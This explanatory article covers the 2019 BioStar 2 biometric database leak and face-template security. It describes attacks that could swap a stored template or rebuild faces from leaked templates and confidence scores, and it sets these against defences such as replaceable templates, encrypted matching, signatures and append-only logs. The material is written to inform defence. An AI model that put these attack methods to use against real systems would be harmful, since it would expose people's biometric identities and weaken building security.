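Cloud companies can also rent out graphics processors that protect data while processing it, which is called confidential computing. This could let a developer run a model on someone else's servers without revealing the weights to the servers' owner. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of the security of language models offered as services, including work on such processors. Researchers had tested defences on real commercial services less than half as often as attacks.

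## Face templates exposed in the BioStar 2 database

In August 2019, researchers working with vpnMentor, a website that reviews privacy software, found the database for BioStar 2 open to the internet. BioStar 2, made by the South Korean company Suprema, unlocks doors for people whose faces or fingerprints it recognises. An intruder who gets into a database like this can take all of the system's stored outputs at once, and perhaps change them, whereas someone copying a classifier has to collect its outputs one query at a time.

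### What the researchers found

Noam Rotem and Ran Locar found Suprema's BioStar 2 database on 5 August 2019 while scanning the internet for unprotected systems. It required no login, and they could search it from a browser by editing the web address. vpnMentor's *Data Breach in Biometric Security Platform Affecting Millions of Users* (2019) describes 27.8 million records totalling 23 gigabytes. The records included face recognition data, photographs of users, more than a million fingerprint records, home addresses, and logs of who had entered which secure area. Many usernames and passwords were in plain text, and The Guardian's *Major breach found in biometrics system used by banks* (2019) reports that these included administrators' passwords. Suprema closed the database on 13 August, six days after the researchers first contacted the company.

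The number of people affected can't be inferred from the number of records, because most records were probably short entries, such as lines in a door log. The average record was about 830 bytes long, while a face template of 512 four-byte numbers takes up 2,048 bytes and a photograph far more. Nobody has published a count of the face templates. vpnMentor guessed from the system's 1.5 million installations that the leak might affect tens of millions of people.

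The figure of one million fingerprints is also an estimate. According to BBC News' *Biostar 2*, the researchers took only hundreds of samples, to limit the invasion of privacy, and used Suprema's own software to turn about six of them into visible fingerprint patterns. These samples are good evidence that the database held real fingerprints, but weaker evidence of how many it held.

Suprema said that the leak affected "significantly less" people than reports had suggested, all of them users of its Cloud API, which lets other programs connect to the online version of BioStar 2. Some of the reported figures were indeed too high. News reports mentioned 5,700 organisations that use AEOS, an access system from the Dutch company Nedap, but Nedap (2019) replied that AEOS connects only to the version of BioStar 2 that customers run on their own servers.

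The company also said it had no indication that anyone had downloaded data. That can't be literally true, because the researchers had taken samples. Suprema may have meant that nobody else had downloaded any. But Rotem told Verdict that the company never asked where he and Locar had connected from, and it would need to know that to tell their visits from a criminal's.

The staffing company Adecco, a BioStar 2 customer, told Belgium's privacy regulator that the leak had compromised the fingerprints and face recognition details of about 2,000 employees, Bloomberg reported. BBC News' *Biostar security software 'leaked a million fingerprints'* reported that the British retailer Tile Mountain, whose data was also exposed, had stopped being an active client in February 2018. If Suprema had deleted the retailer's data then, it would not have been exposed 18 months later.

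### How a door recognises a face

When an employee called Anna joins the company, the system photographs her face, and a model turns the photograph into a template, which is a list of numbers. Real templates often have 128 or 512 numbers, but three are enough to show how matching works. Suppose Anna's stored template is (0.80, 0.60, 0.00). The next morning the light is different, and a new photograph of her gives (0.96, 0.28, 0.00).

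The system compares the two lists by the cosine of the angle between them, as CLIP does with pictures and captions. Both lists have a length of 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products of the matching numbers:

0.80 × 0.96 + 0.60 × 0.28 + 0.00 × 0.00 = 0.94

A stranger's face gives (0.00, 0.80, 0.60), which scores 0.48 against Anna's template. The door opens if the score reaches a threshold. Mai, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, tested the face recognition model FaceNet on photographs from the web. At a threshold of 0.51, FaceNet wrongly accepted 0.1 per cent of comparisons between different people, and at 0.38 it wrongly accepted 1 per cent. The stranger would fail at 0.51 and pass at 0.38, so an intruder who could lower the threshold could let the stranger in without changing a template.

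Some systems measure the distance between the lists instead. For lists with a Euclidean length of 1, the distance is √(2 − 2 × cosine), so requiring a cosine of at least 0.51 is the same as requiring a distance of at most 0.99.

The right threshold depends on the model and the photographs. With a more uniform set of portraits, FaceNet needed a threshold of 0.80 to keep false accepts at 0.1 per cent. The right threshold also depends on how many people the system compares each visitor with. If Anna presents a card first, the system checks only her template. If it has to search 1,000 templates at a false accept rate of 0.1 per cent, and the errors are independent, a stranger has a 63 per cent chance of matching at least one.

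### Changing the template instead of the face

Rotem told The Guardian that he and Locar were "able to change data and add new users". He did not say whether they had altered a real customer's record or only established that they could.

Suppose an intruder replaces Anna's template with the stranger's, (0.00, 0.80, 0.60). When the stranger comes to the door, the camera takes a new photograph, which gives the template (0.00, 0.60, 0.80). The score is 0.96, so the door opens and the log records that Anna came in. The photograph is genuine, the model computed the correct template, and the comparison was accurate. Having the camera sign the photograph would not reveal the swap, because the signature would be valid.

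Anna now scores only 0.22 against her own record, so she can't get in, and her complaint may expose the swap. An intruder could avoid locking her out by adding a second template to her account or creating a new user. vpnMentor points out that an intruder could also delete or alter the activity logs afterwards.

Editing the exposed database might not have affected the doors, because the database may have been only a copy. It ran on Elasticsearch, a search engine that companies often load with copies of records they keep elsewhere. An intruder could still have tried the administrators' passwords, much as the Verkada intruder used a stolen administrator account.

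The danger of editing extends beyond 2019. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Suprema's BioStar* (2026) describes a flaw in BioStar 2's server software that an attacker could exploit over a network without logging in. The flaw is rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, with a high impact on both confidentiality and integrity.

### Turning a template back into a face

Suprema said that nobody could reconstruct a complete image of a face or fingerprint from its templates (Ingersoll, 2019, *Suprema Says Biometric Data Not at Risk, Contradicting Regulator*). That claim is doubtful, at least for faces. Even if true, it would hardly matter for many users, because the leaked database also contained photographs.

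Mai and colleagues assumed that an attacker had a leaked template and could run the model that made it, perhaps by buying the same software, but could not see the model's inner workings. Such an attacker can run many other faces through the model, record the resulting templates, and use these pairs to train a second network that produces a picture of a face from a template. Because this training requires so many faces, the team used artificial ones from an image generator.

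At a false accept rate of 0.1 per cent, the rebuilt faces passed FaceNet's check 95.20 per cent of the time when the team compared them with the photograph behind the template, and 58.05 per cent of the time against a different photograph of the same person. The first rate matters to an attacker breaking into the system that leaked, and the second to one trying another system that uses the same model. On the more uniform portraits, the rates fell to 73.76 and 38.39 per cent. Each reconstruction took less than half a millisecond on a graphics processor, so an attacker could rebuild a million faces in about eight minutes.

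A different company's door or phone probably uses a different model. Han, Li and Denzler (2026) tested that harder case in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*. They started with a public image generator that can draw portraits only from templates made by its own recognition model. They trained a small network to convert the leaked templates into that form, and the generator then drew each face in 2.6 seconds.

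Four other recognition models accepted the portraits 83.7 per cent of the time on average, with rates from 65.7 to 99.2 per cent. These rates are for a false accept rate of 1 per cent, which is looser than in Mai and colleagues' main test. The average fell to 63.3 per cent when the source images were small photographs from the web. An attacker would also have to get the portrait past any check for a live person, or inject it in place of the camera's video.

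A reconstructed face that a recognition model accepts as a match may not look much like the person. Shen, Gan and Xia (2026) tried to fix this in *LBFTI* by training separate networks for the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth, then combining the results into a whole face. In their survey, 85 per cent of participants judged the resulting faces closer to the originals than those from rival methods. The survey did not measure how many people could recognise a stranger from the picture.

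These studies did not test Suprema's templates, which may be harder to invert, but their results make it unsafe to treat any ordinary template as anonymous. Under Chinese rules cited by Shen and colleagues, organisations generally may not store raw face images without a legal reason or separate consent, and must use extracted features instead. This reduces what a thief gets, but the features still contain information about the face.

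### Faces recovered from scores

An attacker may be able to recover a likeness of someone's face without stealing a template. In 2015 Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart described an attack on small face classifiers, using only a person's name and the model's confidence scores. The attacker starts with a blank picture and changes it a little at a time, keeping the changes that raise the score for a name such as "Anna". After enough steps, the picture becomes a blurred likeness of her.

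This is called model inversion. It was an early sign that a model's outputs can reveal the faces it was trained on, as well as help someone copy the model. It usually recovers a general likeness of a person rather than a particular training photograph.

Most face recognition systems now compare templates and can enrol people who were not in the training data. The score in such a system measures how close a picture is to an enrolled person's template, so it puts that person at risk rather than the people in the training data. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) presents an attack that builds each trial picture from a weighted mixture of standard face patterns and adjusts the weights to raise the score. This takes far less searching than adjusting every pixel. Newer attacks often use an image generator to keep the search among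 realistic faces, which makes the results more convincing, but some of the detail may come from the generator and not the victim.

Coarser outputs make the search harder. An attacker who sees a small change raise the score from 0.412 to 0.414 knows to keep it, but if the system rounds both scores to 0.4, the attacker learns nothing from that step and has to try larger changes. Fredrikson and colleagues proposed rounding as a countermeasure.

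A system can go further and return only "accepted" or "refused". Researchers have since developed inversion attacks that need only these labels, but a limit of five attempts gives an attacker very little information. None of these measures helps once the templates have leaked. Mai and colleagues assumed that their attacker could see no scores and had fewer than five attempts.

### Making a stolen template less useful

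vpnMentor advised Suprema to store a hash of each fingerprint instead of the fingerprint itself. This is the right advice for passwords, which people type exactly the same way each time. It does not work for templates, because two pictures of Anna never give exactly the same numbers and their hashes would not match. Ordinary encryption has a related problem, since the system has to decrypt a template before it can compare it.

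If names are stored separately, a thief who steals only the templates does not immediately learn whose they are. But anyone with a collection of named photographs can look for matches. In one of Mai and colleagues' tests, 92.84 per cent of faces rebuilt from templates were matched to the right person in a set of 994 portraits, even though the templates had been made from different pictures.

Splitting each template between two servers is not much better. Han and colleagues rebuilt faces from less than 30 per cent of each template, and these faces fooled one recognition model 32.5 per cent of the time, compared with 76.1 per cent for faces rebuilt from whole templates.

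**Replaceable templates** let an organisation cancel a leaked template and issue another. The system scrambles each user's template with a different secret rule. Suppose Anna's rule is to swap the first two numbers and then make the first one negative. Her stored template becomes (−0.60, 0.80, 0.00), and the next morning's picture becomes (−0.28, 0.96, 0.00). The score is still 0.94. After a leak, the company gives her a new rule, and the stolen template no longer matches. A thief who learned this rule could easily undo it, so practical schemes use rules that are harder to reverse.

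Han and colleagues tested three such schemes by training their attack on the scrambled templates. The table gives the share of rebuilt faces that fooled each recognition model.

| Protection | MobileFace | ElasticFace | GhostFaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 90.7% | 66.5% | 76.9% |
| PolyProtect | 50.3% | 7.1% | 5.6% | 15.4% |
| SlerpFace | 79.4% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 15.4% |
| MLP-Hash, one secret for everyone | 82.1% | 54.7% | 56.5% | 71.6% |

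PolyProtect and SlerpFace helped a great deal against three of the models, but MobileFace, which is designed for phones, still accepted at least half of the faces. The MLP-Hash test was unfavourable to that scheme, because its designers intended each user to have a different secret. The result still shows the risk to an organisation that gives all its users the same one.

Replacing a template also won't stop a thief who has already used the old one to reconstruct a picture of the person's face. Anna's face has not changed, so a good picture of her will match her new template as well as the old one.

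**Matching on encrypted data** keeps the templates secret even from the server that compares them. It uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers to get an encrypted answer. The server calculates Anna's score in encrypted form, and a separate machine with the key decrypts only that score.

Comparing templates while they are encrypted takes longer. Comparing two unencrypted templates takes a few hundred multiplications, which a processor finishes in well under a millisecond. Suppose an encrypted comparison takes a hundredth of a second. If Anna presented a card, the system would compare her face with only one template, and she would not notice the delay. But a gym chain in the leak had 113,796 user records, and searching that many templates one after another would take 19 minutes. Designers can reduce this time by processing many templates together,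 but Han and colleagues still say such methods require a lot of computation and can make recognition less accurate.

An organisation can also avoid keeping a central collection of templates that could be stolen. Phones such as the iPhone store the owner's template in secure hardware on the phone, and a company could put each employee's template on their card. Some organisations don't need templates at all. In December 2019, a minister told the Belgian parliament that the country's regulator considers it excessive for employers to use biometrics just to record when staff arrive and leave, but accepts them for places such as nuclear sites and military complexes (Belgian Chamber of Representatives, *Compte rendu intégral*, 2019).

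### Exposing an edited record

Even homomorphic encryption would not have stopped someone from swapping Anna's template, because anyone with the public key can encrypt a stranger's template and put it in her record.

A digital signature would stop an intruder from getting through a door by swapping the face template in an employee's record. When an employee enrols, the enrolment machine signs the template together with the employee's user number, permissions and the date. The door reader checks the signature before it compares faces, so it rejects a template that an intruder has written into the database or copied from another employee's record. This works only if the signing key is not on the database server.

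Signatures alone do not prevent two attacks. An intruder could restore a dismissed employee's old signed record, or use an administrator's password to enrol a stranger in the normal way. The enrolment machine would then sign the stranger's template, just as Nikon's camera signed a picture from another camera. Requiring a second person to approve each enrolment would make the second attack harder.

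An append-only log can expose both. Each entry contains a hash of the entry before it, so deleting entry 500 leaves entry 501 with a hash that matches nothing. The intruder could hide the deletion by recalculating every later hash, but if the system sends the latest hash to a separate machine every minute, the intruder can rewrite at most the last minute of entries without detection. The log doesn't prevent a false enrolment, but it records when it happened and which account did it. If the log also lists cancelled templates and the door reader checks it, the dismissed employee stays locked out.

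The same method protects detections and scores. The door reader can sign a record containing the hash of the photograph, the user number, the threshold, the score and the decision. If an intruder later changes a score of 0.48 to 0.94 to make a stranger's visit look like Anna's, the signature will no longer match the record. An investigator who still has the photograph and template can also recalculate the score. A licence plate reader could sign the plate, the confidence score and the camera number, so that changing the record to show the car at a different camera would be detectable.

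A common type of signature takes 64 bytes, so signing all 27.8 million records in the BioStar 2 database would have added only about 1.8 gigabytes to the existing 23.
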